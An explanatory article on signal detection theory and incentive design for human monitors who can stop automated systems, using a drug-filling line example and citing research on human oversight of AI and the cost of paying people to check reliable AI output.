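# How rewards for detection and penalties for false alarms change the way people monitor automated systems

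## The four outcomes of a monitoring decision

Many automated systems have a human monitor who can stop them. Operators watch production lines and chemical plants, and clinicians check what diagnostic software has found in a scan. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also expects the people who oversee high-risk AI to be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). A monitor can err by letting a fault continue or by stopping a system that was working. Paying monitors for caught faults gives them a reason to stop the system on less evidence, and docking their pay for needless stops gives them a reason to wait for more.

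An imaginary operator at a drug factory watches an automated line that fills vials with medicine. Every ten minutes, a screen shows a deviation score that software computes from weight and pressure sensors. The line works properly in most of these periods, but in some a nozzle has drifted and the vials hold too little. Faulty periods tend to produce higher scores, but the sensors are noisy, so a period without a fault sometimes scores high and a faulty one low. The operator can press a button that stops the line and holds back the last ten minutes' vials for a check. She has to use the score to decide whether to press it, before anyone knows whether there is a fault.

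Her two choices and the two possible states of the line make four outcomes.

| | The line is faulty | The line is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops it | Hit | False alarm |
| The operator lets it run | Miss | Correct rejection |

A payoff table assigns a gain or a loss to each of the four outcomes. *Bias and Incentive*, an online tutorial from decidables, lets readers try one. In one round, the player gains $90 for a hit and loses $90 for a miss, but gains $10 for a correct rejection and loses $10 for a false alarm. In a second round, a false alarm costs more than a miss. The evidence is equally good in both rounds, but a sensible player reports a signal far more often in the first.

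The underlying framework is signal detection theory, which began with radar. A radar receiver produces a fluctuating voltage, and an observer has to decide whether it contains an echo or only noise. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how the observer should make that decision and derived the best possible receiver for several cases. In the same year, the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the idea to human vision. David Green and Swets set out the full theory for psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, in a 1966 book that is still the standard reference. They objected that older methods could not distinguish a person with keen senses from a person who was quick to say yes.

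### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose the factory's engineers collect many scores from periods when they know the line was sound, and plot how often each score occurs. They get a bell curve centred on 50. Scores from periods with a known fault form a second bell curve, centred on 70. Both curves have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the scores in each lie within 10 points of its centre. The curves overlap. A score of 35 almost certainly comes from a sound line and a score of 85 almost certainly from a faulty one, but a score of 60 is equally common in both conditions.

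Sensitivity is how well the monitor can tell faulty from sound, regardless of how willing she is to stop. Researchers usually measure it with d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Here the centres are 20 points apart and the standard deviation is 10, so d′ is 2. If the curves lay on top of each other, d′ would be 0 and the score would be useless. This calculation assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. In real data the widths often differ, and researchers then use related measures that allow for this.

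The operator needs a threshold, the amount of evidence at which she stops the line, because sensitivity alone does not determine what she does at a score of 60. If her threshold is 60, she stops the line whenever the score is above 60. Her hit rate is the share of the faulty curve to the right of 60, about 84 percent, and her miss rate is the share to the left, 16 percent. Her false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve to the right of 60, also 16 percent.

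If she raises the threshold to 70, false alarms become rare, because only about 2 percent of sound periods score that high, but she misses the half of faulty periods that score below 70. If she lowers it to 50, she catches nearly every fault but also stops half of the sound periods. Moving the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, because any move that takes in more of one curve takes in more of the other. Reducing both requires separating the curves, with better sensors, a clearer display, more training or closer attention. According to decidables, sensitivity determines how many errors a person makes, and the threshold determines which kind.

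Observers also have more control over their threshold than over their sensitivity. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, describe sensitivity as limited by the stimulus, the observer's eyesight, and the available attention and motivation, while the threshold is largely the observer's own choice. A payoff table can therefore change the threshold directly and immediately, without training. It is harder to say whether payoffs can also increase attention and thereby improve sensitivity.

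Researchers cannot see the curves in a person's head, but they can recover both quantities from behaviour. They need the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, and a function z that converts a proportion into standard deviations (84 percent becomes +1, 50 percent becomes 0, 16 percent becomes −1). Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The second quantity, c, gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. When the operator's threshold is at 60, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. When it is at 70, her hit rate is 50 percent and her false-alarm rate is 2.3 percent, so d′ is still 0 − (−2) = 2, but c is +1. She distinguishes signals from noise as well as before but needs stronger evidence before she reports a signal, so an observer who knew only her hit rates might wrongly conclude that she had become worse at her job.

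The formulas fail when a monitor misses no faults or raises no false alarms, because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1. This happens often when faults are few. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults. With this correction, a monitor who caught five faults out of five gets a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92 percent.

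### Base rate

The curves show how scores are distributed when the line is faulty and when it is sound. They don't show the base rate, which is how often the line is faulty regardless of the score.

Suppose the line runs for 1,000 ten-minute periods, roughly a month of full-time work for one operator, and is faulty in 50 of them, a base rate of 5 percent. The first three rows below show the average results when the same operator uses three different thresholds. In the last row, the factory has bought better sensors, which move the centre of the faulty curve up to 80 and raise d′ to 3, and the threshold is again midway between the curves.

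| Threshold | d′ | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 49 | 1 | 475 | 475 |
| 60 | 2 | 42 | 8 | 151 | 799 |
| 70 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 928 |
| 65, better sensors | 3 | 47 | 3 | 63 | 887 |

With the threshold at 60, the operator stops the line 193 times and finds a fault 42 times. Nearly four in five stops are false alarms, although she judges 84 percent of both faulty and sound periods correctly. Sound periods are so much more common that the 16 percent she misjudges outnumber the faults she finds. If half of the 1,000 periods were faulty, she would make about 421 hits and 79 false alarms with the same threshold, and a supervisor reviewing the record of stops would think much better of her.

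Rare faults also make accuracy a poor measure of monitoring. An operator who never touches the button is right in 950 periods out of 1,000 but catches no faults, while one who stops at 60 is right in only 841. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a related objection to how researchers evaluate AI decision aids. They mostly measure accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and neither shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

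Counting only hits is no better, because an operator who presses the button every ten minutes catches all 50 faults but also halts 950 sound periods. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* likewise argues that a test of how well people check for errors rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors they find. It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors and penalizing candidates who "correct" them.

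A low base rate favours a strict threshold, because a high score is then more likely to come from a harmless case, but payoffs can favour a lenient one. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of an airport baggage screener. A false alarm means a second search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss may mean a bomb on a plane, so the payoffs favour stopping bags on slight evidence. But hardly any bags contain bombs, which favours letting them through. Once the payoffs are known, weighing them against the base rate is a matter of arithmetic, but deciding whose payoffs to use is harder.

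### The employer's costs and the monitor's payoffs

At the drug factory, any stop costs $1,000 in lost production and checks, whether or not the engineers find a fault. Letting a faulty line run costs $10,000, because the company has to recall the vials. The employer bears all of these costs. The operator has her own payoffs, some in money and some not. She gets thanks for a hit, blame for a miss, and an irritated shift manager and a form to fill in for a false alarm. Landy notes that the entries in a payoff table may be sums of money or units of psychological utility, so all of her payoffs can go into one table, with a rough dollar value for what each outcome is worth to her.

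| Outcome | Employer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | −$1,000 | +$20 |
| Miss | −$10,000 | −$40 |
| False alarm | −$1,000 | −$30 |
| Correct rejection | $0 | $0 |

When the line is faulty, stopping it leaves the employer $9,000 better off than letting it run. When it is sound, stopping it leaves the employer $1,000 worse off. The corresponding differences for the operator are $60 and $30, a ratio of two to one rather than nine to one. Because her ratio is lower, she will want more evidence before stopping the line than the company would like, even if she is neither lazy nor careless. The smaller sums alone would not have this effect. If she could lose her job over a single miss and nobody minded false alarms, she would err the other way and stop the line at the slightest rise in the score.

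A threshold is therefore good only relative to a goal. Maniscalco and colleagues stress this point, and note that a threshold that maximises accuracy may be a poor one for maximising reward. Goals can also differ between people, so the best threshold under the operator's payoffs can be expensive for the factory.

Research on AI oversight has identified the same gap. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and what they call fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. Conflicting interests can undermine those intentions, as when a hiring manager is supposed to correct unfair rankings by an AI system but is also responsible for inviting only the strongest candidates. Similarly,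 overseers who have to file a report each time they override the system may let its output stand if they doubt that they could justify the override. Sterz and colleagues offer this as a plausible side effect of accountability, not a measured one. In the payoff table, the reporting requirement lowers the payoff for every override, including hits, but only for the monitor.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. The negative consequences people expect from errors and interventions affect how they read those cues. The effort, expense or reputational damage involved in intervening affects whether they can act on them. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such targets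 put monitors at a disadvantage when they intervene or take time to check an output.

Monitoring therefore takes two kinds of effort. One is the work of stopping the line, which belongs in the cells for hits and false alarms. The other is the work of reading the score carefully, which is needed in every period whatever the outcome and isn't included in any of the four cells. An employer can count stops but usually can't observe how carefully someone reads the score.

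### Two meanings of "conservative"

The research literature uses "conservative" in two senses. The more common one describes where the threshold is. Landy calls a high threshold conservative and a low one liberal, so a conservative monitor in this sense makes few false alarms and many misses. This usage is awkward for safety engineers, for whom the conservative choice is usually to shut down when in doubt.

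In studies of how people respond to payoffs, "conservatism" means moving the threshold in the right direction but not far enough, as people in laboratory tests commonly do. Suppose the operator's threshold is at 60 and the company raises the penalty for misses so much that 50 would now serve her best. If she lowers her threshold only to 55, a psychologist would call the change conservative, even though the new threshold is more liberal than the old one and lies on the liberal side of the midpoint.

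A monitor with a strict threshold needs more evidence before stopping the system than one with a lenient threshold. The literature often calls the threshold a "criterion" or "cutoff". Under-adjustment means moving the threshold in the right direction but less far than the payoffs warrant. It can leave a monitor too strict or too lenient, depending on where she started.

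## The threshold that a payoff table makes best

The operator at the drug factory does best to stop the line whenever stopping pays more, on average, than letting it run. That depends on q, the probability that the line is faulty given the score on her screen. If she stops, she receives the payoff for a hit with probability q and the payoff for a false alarm with probability 1 − q. If she lets the line run, she receives the payoff for a miss with probability q and for a correct rejection otherwise. Writing V for the value of each outcome, she should stop when

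$$q\,V_{\text{hit}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{false alarm}} > q\,V_{\text{miss}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{correct rejection}}.$$

Rearranging gives a cutoff for q, the stopping probability:

$$q^* = \frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}} - V_{\text{false alarm}}}{(V_{\text{correct rejection}} - V_{\text{false alarm}}) + (V_{\text{hit}} - V_{\text{miss}})}.$$

The numerator is what she loses by stopping the line when it is sound. The other term in the denominator is what she gains by stopping it when it is faulty. If the two are equal, she should stop the line when a fault is more likely than not. If the gain is much larger than the loss, she should stop it even when a fault is unlikely. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same cutoff for software that sorts cases into two classes, and gives the example of a bank sensibly refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

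The screen shows a score and not a probability, so the operator needs one more step. Bayes' theorem says that the odds of a fault after seeing the score equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is on a faulty line than on a sound one. Putting this into the rule gives the best threshold on the likelihood ratio:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{no fault})}{P(\text{fault})} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}} - V_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} - V_{\text{miss}}}.$$

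The best threshold depends on the product of the base rate and the payoffs, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that a classification problem stays the same as long as the ratio of base rate times cost is constant. If faults become half as common and the penalty for a miss doubles, the operator should keep the same threshold.

### The rule on the filling line

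For the line's two bell curves, the likelihood ratio of a score s is e^((s − 60)/5). It is 1 at a score of 60, 2.7 at 65 and 7.4 at 70. With a base rate of 5 percent, the odds against a fault are 19 to 1 before she looks at the screen.

Suppose the company pays her $10 for each hit, deducts $2 for each false alarm, and pays nothing for the other two outcomes. Then β* is 19 × 2/10 = 3.8, which corresponds to a score of about 66.7 and a 17 percent chance of a fault. The table shows the effect of changing only the deduction. The last two columns give the average result over 1,000 periods, of which 50 are faulty.

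| Deduction per false alarm | β* | Stopping probability | Score | Hits (rate) | False alarms (rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0% | any | 50 (100%) | 950 (100%) |
| $0.20 | 0.38 | 2% | 55.2 | 47 (93%) | 288 (30%) |
| $2 | 3.8 | 17% | 66.7 | 32 (63%) | 45 (4.8%) |
| $10 | 19 | 50% | 74.7 | 16 (32%) | 6 (0.7%) |

Raising the deduction from $2 to $10 halves the number of faults she catches, although her eyesight, the sensors and the reward for a hit stay the same. With no deduction, she should press the button every ten minutes without reading the score. With a $0.20 deduction, her stopping probability of 2 percent is below the base rate of 5 percent, so she should stop the line by default and let it run only when the score is below 55.

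The formula for β* needs both differences to be positive. Maniscalco and colleagues note that no best threshold exists when either difference is zero or the two have opposite signs, and that when both are negative the formula gives the worst threshold. The differences could easily have opposite signs at the factory. If the paperwork after a stop bothers the operator more than a missed fault does, stopping leaves her worse off even when she is right, so she has no reason to stop at any score on the screen.

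Sensitivity doesn't appear in β* or in the stopping probability, but it affects where on the scale the threshold falls. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) places the best threshold (ln β*)/d′ standard deviations from the midpoint between the curves. With a d′ of 2 and the $2 deduction, that is 0.67 standard deviations above the midpoint. With the better sensors that raise d′ to 3, it is only 0.45, and she would catch 85 percent of faults with 2.6 percent false alarms. With sensors so poor that d′ is 0.5, the distance grows to 2.7 standard deviations. She would then be right to stop for fewer than one fault in a hundred, because scores from such sensors are hardly ever strong enough evidence to justify stopping.

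### Which changes in pay matter

Doubling every payoff does not change β*, because the factor cancels. Adding the same amount to all four outcomes, as an hourly wage does, also has no effect. Elkan points out both, and concludes that a table with four entries has only one degree of freedom for the decision. Adding a constant to both outcomes of one state has no effect either, though this is less obvious. If the company gave the operator $5 for every faulty period, whether or not she caught the fault, the difference between a hit and a miss would still be $10.

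Rewarding each hit with $10 and fining each miss $10 therefore produce the same best threshold. They result in different pay for the operator, which affects who would accept the job.

Paying for one *action* does move the threshold. Suppose the factory adds a production bonus of $1 for every period in which the line runs, perhaps only to increase output. The bonus raises the payoff for both correct rejections and misses, since the line runs in both cases. Stopping a sound line now loses her $3 instead of $2, and stopping a faulty one gains her $9 instead of $10. The probability of a fault at which she should stop rises from 17 to 25 percent, and her hit rate falls from 63 to 53 percent. With a bonus of $10 a period, she should never stop the line.

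Double counting is another way to get the ratio wrong. Elkan criticises a widely used table for loan decisions that lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, as forgone profit, and 0 for accepting one. He recommends measuring every entry from the bank's position before the decision. Refusing any customer brings in no money, so the refusal should be 0 and the acceptance a gain of 1. Both versions give the same threshold, because the correction shifts both entries for a good customer by the same amount, but only the corrected one gives the right total. A bank that entered the profit in both places would double the apparent cost of a wrong refusal and lend too freely.

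### Matching pay to the employer's costs

If the employer wants the monitor to stop when stopping is best for the employer, the monitor's payoff table must have the same threshold probability for stopping as the employer's. The amounts in the monitor's table can be much smaller.

On a line that fills a cheaper product, a miss costs the employer $1,000, a needless stop costs $20, and the other outcomes cost nothing. The employer's stopping probability is 20/1,020, or about 2 percent. If the operator earns $10 per hit, the deduction per false alarm therefore has to be 20 cents, which keeps the ratio at 1 to 50. A manager might well think 20 cents is too small and deduct $2 instead. Over 1,000 periods, an operator who responds perfectly to her pay makes errors that cost the employer about $9,200 with the 20-cent deduction. With the $2 deduction they cost $19,400, slightly more than the $19,000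 the employer would lose if she stopped the line every time.

Stopping the drug line gains the company $9,000 if there is a fault and loses it $1,000 if there isn't, so stopping pays for the company when the probability of a fault is above 10 percent. The operator gains $60 or loses $30, so stopping pays for her only above 33 percent. If she follows her own interest, she catches 45 percent of faults instead of the 73 percent the company would like, which costs the company about $63,000 per 1,000 periods.

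The company could close the gap by adding $210 to the reward for each hit, so that the operator gains $270 by stopping a faulty line and still loses $30 by stopping a sound one. At the new threshold, this would cost about $7,700 per 1,000 periods. Alternatively, after each false alarm, the company could fill in the forms itself and pay her a little for the trouble. If this help were worth $23.33 to her, a false alarm would cost her only $6.67, and the ratio of gain to loss would again be 9 to 1. Provided the help costs the company about what it is worth to her, the total would be around $1,900. She would still lose something on each false alarm, so she would have no reason to stop the line needlessly unless the compensation exceeded $30.

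These calculations require the employer to know how much each outcome matters to the monitor. The employer sets the cash payoffs, but the rest come from colleagues, supervisors and the monitor's own conscience, so a ratio that looks right in cash alone may be wrong once they are included.

### The flat maximum

A monitor who gets the ratio right can find the best threshold, but she may have little reason to use it. For the operator who earns $10 per hit and loses $2 per false alarm, the table below shows the average bonus over 1,000 periods if she misplaces her threshold.

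| Threshold, compared with the best score of 66.7 | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 10 points too low | −$25 |
| 5 points too low | $168 |
| 2 points too low | $216 |
| Best | $224 |
| 2 points too high | $218 |
| 5 points too high | $188 |
| 10 points too high | $119 |

An error of two points costs her less than $10 over the equivalent of a month's work, because stopping and waiting are worth nearly the same to her when the score is close to the threshold. At exactly 66.7, they are worth the same. At 65, the chance of a fault is about 12.5 percent, and stopping loses her 50 cents on average. The loss becomes noticeable only if she misjudges scores well away from the threshold or misjudges a great many scores.

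Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, argued that this flatness occurs in almost any task in which a person places a cutoff on a continuous scale. Experimenters had been using payoffs as instructions, assuming that subjects who want money will reveal what they perceive. Winterfeldt and Edwards thought this was the best theory available, but that payoffs were weak instructions because they show a subject what he should do but "don't punish him much for not doing it". In a task with equal base rates, where a correct answer earns one unit and an error nothing, they found that a subject whose cutoff is a full standard deviation from the best one loses only about 10 percent of the expected winnings. Even a subject who picked a new cutoff at random on every trial, anywhere between a probability of 0 and 1, would lose no more than 12 percent if all probabilities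 were equally common.

The 10 percent figure doesn't carry over to the filling line, where an error of one standard deviation costs the operator about half her bonus if her threshold is too high and more than all of it if it is too low. Part of the difference is that Winterfeldt and Edwards's subject also earns money for correct rejections, so her losses are a smaller share of a larger total. If the operator also earns $25 an hour, or about $4,200 over the same 1,000 periods, the $36 she loses by setting her threshold five points too high is less than 1 percent of her pay. Sound periods are so common that a threshold set too low quickly produces many false alarms, so an operator who is unsure where the best threshold lies has some reason to set hers higher.

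On the line for the cheaper product, with pay correctly set at $10 and 20 cents, an operator whose threshold is one standard deviation too strict loses $77 of bonus, while her employer loses $7,700. Multiplying all her payoffs by ten would leave the best threshold unchanged but raise her loss to $770. Winterfeldt and Edwards also recommended larger stakes to experimenters, adding that although these leave the *relative* loss unchanged, "no one pays off in" relative losses. They showed that in symmetric tasks the payoff maximum is sharpest at a d′ between 2 and 3, and that the threshold makes less difference when the evidence is very good or very bad.

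The flatness of the payoff curve near its maximum also makes monitors harder to assess. A person who loses little by letting her threshold vary may let it vary, which makes her look less perceptive than she is. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that enough variation to lower her apparent d′ from a true 2.0 to 1.4 would cost her less than 10 percent of her winnings. An employer who saw the lower figure might send her for training she doesn't need. Winterfeldt and Edwards also suspected that flat maxima help to explain why people's thresholds tend to fall short of the best ones. Maddox and Bohil later tested this idea experimentally against rival explanations in *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*.

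### When the monitor can wait

So far the operator has judged each ten-minute period by itself. But a nozzle that has drifted usually stays that way until somebody fixes it, so several middling scores in a row can be more alarming than a single high score. Waiting gives her more evidence, but it also means more underfilled vials if there is a fault.

The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev formulated and solved this problem in the 1960s. Let T be the moment the monitor stops the system and θ the unknown moment at which the fault begins. In the version with explicit costs given in *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022), she tries to minimise

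$$F \times P(T < \theta) + D \times E[(T-\theta)^+],$$

where F is the cost of a false alarm, D is the cost of each unit of delay, and (T − θ)⁺ is the length of the delay if she stops after the fault begins and zero if she stops before. A miss has no entry of its own. Missing a fault now just means catching it later, at a price that grows.

Shiryaev assumed that a fault that has not yet begun is equally likely to begin in any period. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reports that he proved the best rule under this assumption is to track the probability that the fault has begun and stop the first time it crosses a fixed threshold. To update the probability, the operator first adds the chance that a fault has begun since the last reading, then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new score.

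Suppose a fault has a 1 percent chance of beginning in each period, the line has just been serviced, and the next three scores are 64, 65 and 66, with likelihood ratios of 2.2, 2.7 and 3.3. The probability that a fault is present rises to 2 percent after the first score, 8 percent after the second and 25 percent after the third. If the score of 66 had come first, it would have raised the probability to only 3 percent.

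Fainter faults take much longer to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a noisy signal whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th reading. The change was not visible in a plot of the signal. Shiryaev's running probability that the change had occurred stayed near zero until the change, then climbed and crossed a threshold of 0.8 about 500 readings later. A lower threshold would have caught the change sooner but risked more false alarms.

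The best threshold depends on how fast evidence arrives as well as on the penalties, so computing it usually takes numerical work. The direction in which it moves is easier to determine. Liang (2026) proved in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* that if the penalty for a false alarm stays fixed, raising the penalty for delay always makes it best to stop earlier, even when the quality of the evidence changes from moment to moment.

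The four-outcome pay table is therefore incomplete when faults persist. An operator who earns $10 for a hit, however late, and loses $2 for a false alarm has an incentive to wait until she is nearly certain. To match the employer's interests, her pay must fall with each period of delay, and the ratio of that deduction to the false-alarm deduction must equal D/F. Winterfeldt and Edwards report that expected earnings also vary little across stopping rules. They cite an argument by the statistician Morris DeGroot that, when each further look costs little, that cost affects the best stopping rule much more than the payoffs for the final answer do.

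Often the monitor can do something other than wait, such as calling for a check. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) analyzes the medical version, in which a doctor can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, and derives two thresholds that separate these choices. Suppose the operator on the drug line can have a vial weighed by hand for $100, and the weighing shows for certain whether the line is faulty. Letting the line run costs the company $10,000 times the probability of a fault. Stopping costs $1,000. Weighing costs $100, plus $1,000 if it finds a fault. Weighing is then the cheapest choice when the probability of a fault is between about 1 and 90 percent, so two thresholds replace the single threshold of 10 percent. A less reliable check would narrow the range.

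### Unknown base rates, risk and systems that react

The rule assumes that the operator knows how common faults are. If she believes the base rate is 1 percent when it is really 5 percent, she will compute a β* of 19.8 and wait for a score of about 75. She would behave almost identically if she knew the true base rate and the deduction for a false alarm were $10 instead of $2. Someone who saw only her decisions couldn't tell whether the cause was a mistaken belief or a harsh penalty, and lowering the penalty wouldn't correct a mistaken belief.

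An operator who hears about a change in the base rate can easily correct for it. Elkan's general formula amounts to multiplying the odds of a fault by the new prior odds and dividing by the old. A score that meant a 17 percent chance of a fault when 5 percent of periods were faulty means less than 4 percent when only 1 percent are. The stopping probability stays at 17 percent, so the operator needs a higher score to reach it.

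When nobody knows the base rate, engineers can use rules that don't need it. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the CuSum procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for quality control. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The scores of 64, 65 and 66 would bring the total to 3. For a given average time between false alarms, CuSum gives the shortest worst-case delay, in a precise sense. Somebody still has to choose that average time, which means judging how bad false alarms are compared with delay.

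People may also dislike not knowing the odds, whatever the odds are. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* analyses how this dislike affects doctors who are uncertain about the probability of disease. It makes testing more attractive to doctors who would otherwise not treat, and less attractive to those who would otherwise treat. A monitor whose default is to let the system run resembles the doctor who would not treat, and so might call for more checks than the simple rule recommends.

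The rule also assumes that the monitor is indifferent to risk, caring only about average payoffs. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, showed that risk aversion lowers the probability of illness at which a doctor should treat, because effective treatment rules out the worst outcome, being ill and untreated. *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk* reports a laboratory experiment in which people's average threshold for choosing treatment was a 29.3 percent probability of illness. Indifference to risk would have put the threshold at 50 percent, and risk aversion accounted for three quarters of the difference.

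Risk aversion can make an operator stop the line more or less often, even under two payoff tables with the same β*. When she earns $10 for a hit and loses $2 for a false alarm, letting the line run always pays zero and stopping is a gamble, so risk aversion makes her stop less. If the company instead fines her $10 for a miss and $2 for a false alarm, letting the line run risks the larger loss, so risk aversion makes her stop more. Loss aversion also affects the two tables differently. If she feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the probability of a fault at which she stops rises from 17 to 29 percent under the first table but stays at 17 percent under the second.

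Small bonuses repeated a thousand times average out, and Winterfeldt and Edwards saw little reason to worry about risk in that setting. But Wendt (1973), in *Some Criticisms of the General Models Used in Decision Making Experiments*, objected that maximising the average can ruin anyone whom a single large loss could put out of business. The opposite policy, minimax, chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax, the operator on the drug line would stop in every period, since a stop never costs more than $1,000. Wendt accepted that this policy suits contests with a hostile opponent better than random faults. He discussed a compromise that weights both the average and the worst case. If the drug company gave the worst case a weight of 5 percent, the probability of a fault at which the operator should stop would fall from 10 to about 5 percent. An employer that could not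 survive a recall may have good reason to want a more lenient threshold than its average costs suggest, and would have to set the monitor's pay accordingly.

The derivation also assumes that d′ and the base rate are fixed. But d′ depends on how carefully the operator reads the score, and careful reading takes effort. A fixed base rate is a reasonable assumption for a nozzle but not for a person or system that behaves differently when watched.

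## Paying for attention that the employer cannot see

Suppose the operator would give up $1 to avoid studying the screen for a ten-minute period. At $10 per hit and $2 per false alarm, she earns only about 22 cents a period even with a perfectly placed threshold, so she is better off ignoring the screen. The employer can't pay her directly for attention it can't see, a problem economists call hidden effort, or moral hazard.

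A bonus can repay the effort only through the extra faults that looking uncovers. Suppose that looking raises her chance of catching a fault from 0 to 0.6, and leave false alarms aside for the moment. If a share p of periods is faulty, looking adds 0.6p hits per period on average, so the reward R for each hit has to satisfy

$$0.6\,p\,R \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R \ge \frac{1}{0.6\,p}.$$

The reward R must be at least $33 when faults occur in 5 percent of periods and about $1,670 when they occur in 0.1 percent, even though the work is the same.

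Her incentive depends only on the difference in pay between a hit and a miss, so the company could try fining her $1,670 for each miss instead. But at $25 an hour she earns $200 a day, and she would probably resign before she paid. Economists call such a lower limit on what a worker can end up with "limited liability", whether it comes from the law, her savings or her freedom to leave. The employer therefore has to create most of the difference with rewards.

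On the line with few faults, an attentive operator would collect the $1,670 reward about once in seven weeks. That averages $1 a period, just enough to compensate her for her effort. If she dislikes risk, she will want more. A reward that large also gives anyone who can reach the nozzles a reason to loosen one to create a fault.

### A floor and a ceiling for the penalty

The $33 minimum does not account for an easier way to collect rewards: stopping the line every ten minutes without reading anything. A penalty for false alarms prevents this, but if the penalty is too large, the operator's safest choice is never to stop the line. Suppose faults occur in 5 percent of periods and each hit pays $60. If the operator looks, she catches 63 percent of faults and stops the line in 4.8 percent of periods without a fault, as she did with the threshold at 66.7. Her average gain per period, after subtracting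 $1 for the effort of looking, is as follows.

| Penalty per false alarm | Look and decide | Always stop, without looking | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.84 | $2.05 | $0 |
| $10 | $0.43 | −$6.50 | $0 |
| $25 | −$0.25 | −$20.75 | $0 |

Looking is better than stopping blindly only if the penalty is above about $2.30, and better than never stopping only if the penalty is below about $19.50. An operator who also adjusts her threshold to the penalty gains slightly more from looking, which widens the range to between $1.80 and $23.

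The range shrinks quickly as the reward falls. With the hit and false-alarm rates again held fixed, only penalties between $1.90 and $5.70 work at a reward of $40, and no penalty works at $34. A manager who cuts the bonus and keeps the penalty may therefore lose the operator's attention altogether, whereas the theory of thresholds alone would predict only that the operator becomes somewhat stricter about raising an alarm.

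Hidden effort also changes the advice on matching the employer's costs. Doubling every payoff leaves β\* unchanged but doubles the return to looking. On the line that fills the cheaper product, the correct ratio of reward to penalty was 50 to 1, so a reward of $60 calls for a penalty of $1.20, which is below the floor. The ratio would give the operator the right threshold, but she would press the button every ten minutes instead of reading the score. To make reading the score worthwhile for her, the company has to raise the payments to about $102 and $2.04. On the drug line, where the ratio was 9 to 1, a $60 reward goes with a penalty of $6.67, which is high enough.

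### Why more reliable AI makes oversight dearer

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a version of this problem in *The human-AI contracting paradox* (2025). When an AI system rarely errs, a worker who approves everything it produces is nearly always right. As the AI improves, an employer who pays for accuracy must therefore pay more to make checking worthwhile.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat that result as a special case of a more general one. In their model, the AI errs with probability p, and the worker chooses how hard to check its output. Checking harder catches a larger share of errors, but the employer can't observe how hard she checks. She knows p, wants only more pay and less effort, and never makes a correct output wrong. The employer bases pay on whether each final output is correct, and pay can't fall below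 zero. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the worker is indifferent to risk, the average pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

On the filling line, however, average pay could stay at $1 a period no matter how rare faults became, because the employer rewards something different. The table applies both schemes to an operator whose effort costs $1 and who catches 60 percent of faults when she looks, again ignoring false alarms.

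| Share of periods with faults | Smallest reward that makes looking worthwhile | Average pay per period, rewarding each caught fault | Average pay per period, rewarding each correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | $1 | $33 |
| 1% | $167 | $1 | $166 |
| 0.1% | $1,667 | $1 | $1,666 |

An employer who rewards every correct result also pays for the results the machine got right by itself. The drug company can avoid this because engineers check the vials after each stop, so it knows when the operator has caught a defect. An employer whose staff review AI-written documents could do the same by keeping the AI's draft and paying for confirmed corrections. The paradox is most serious where nobody can tell whether a correct output was right from the start or had an error that someone fixed.

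Yin and colleagues also prove that, for a given number of tasks, average pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, even under cleverer rules based on correctness alone. But the minimum pay they derive for the general case rises much more slowly. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which little more than doubles as p falls from 5 to 0.1 percent, while 1/p grows fiftyfold.

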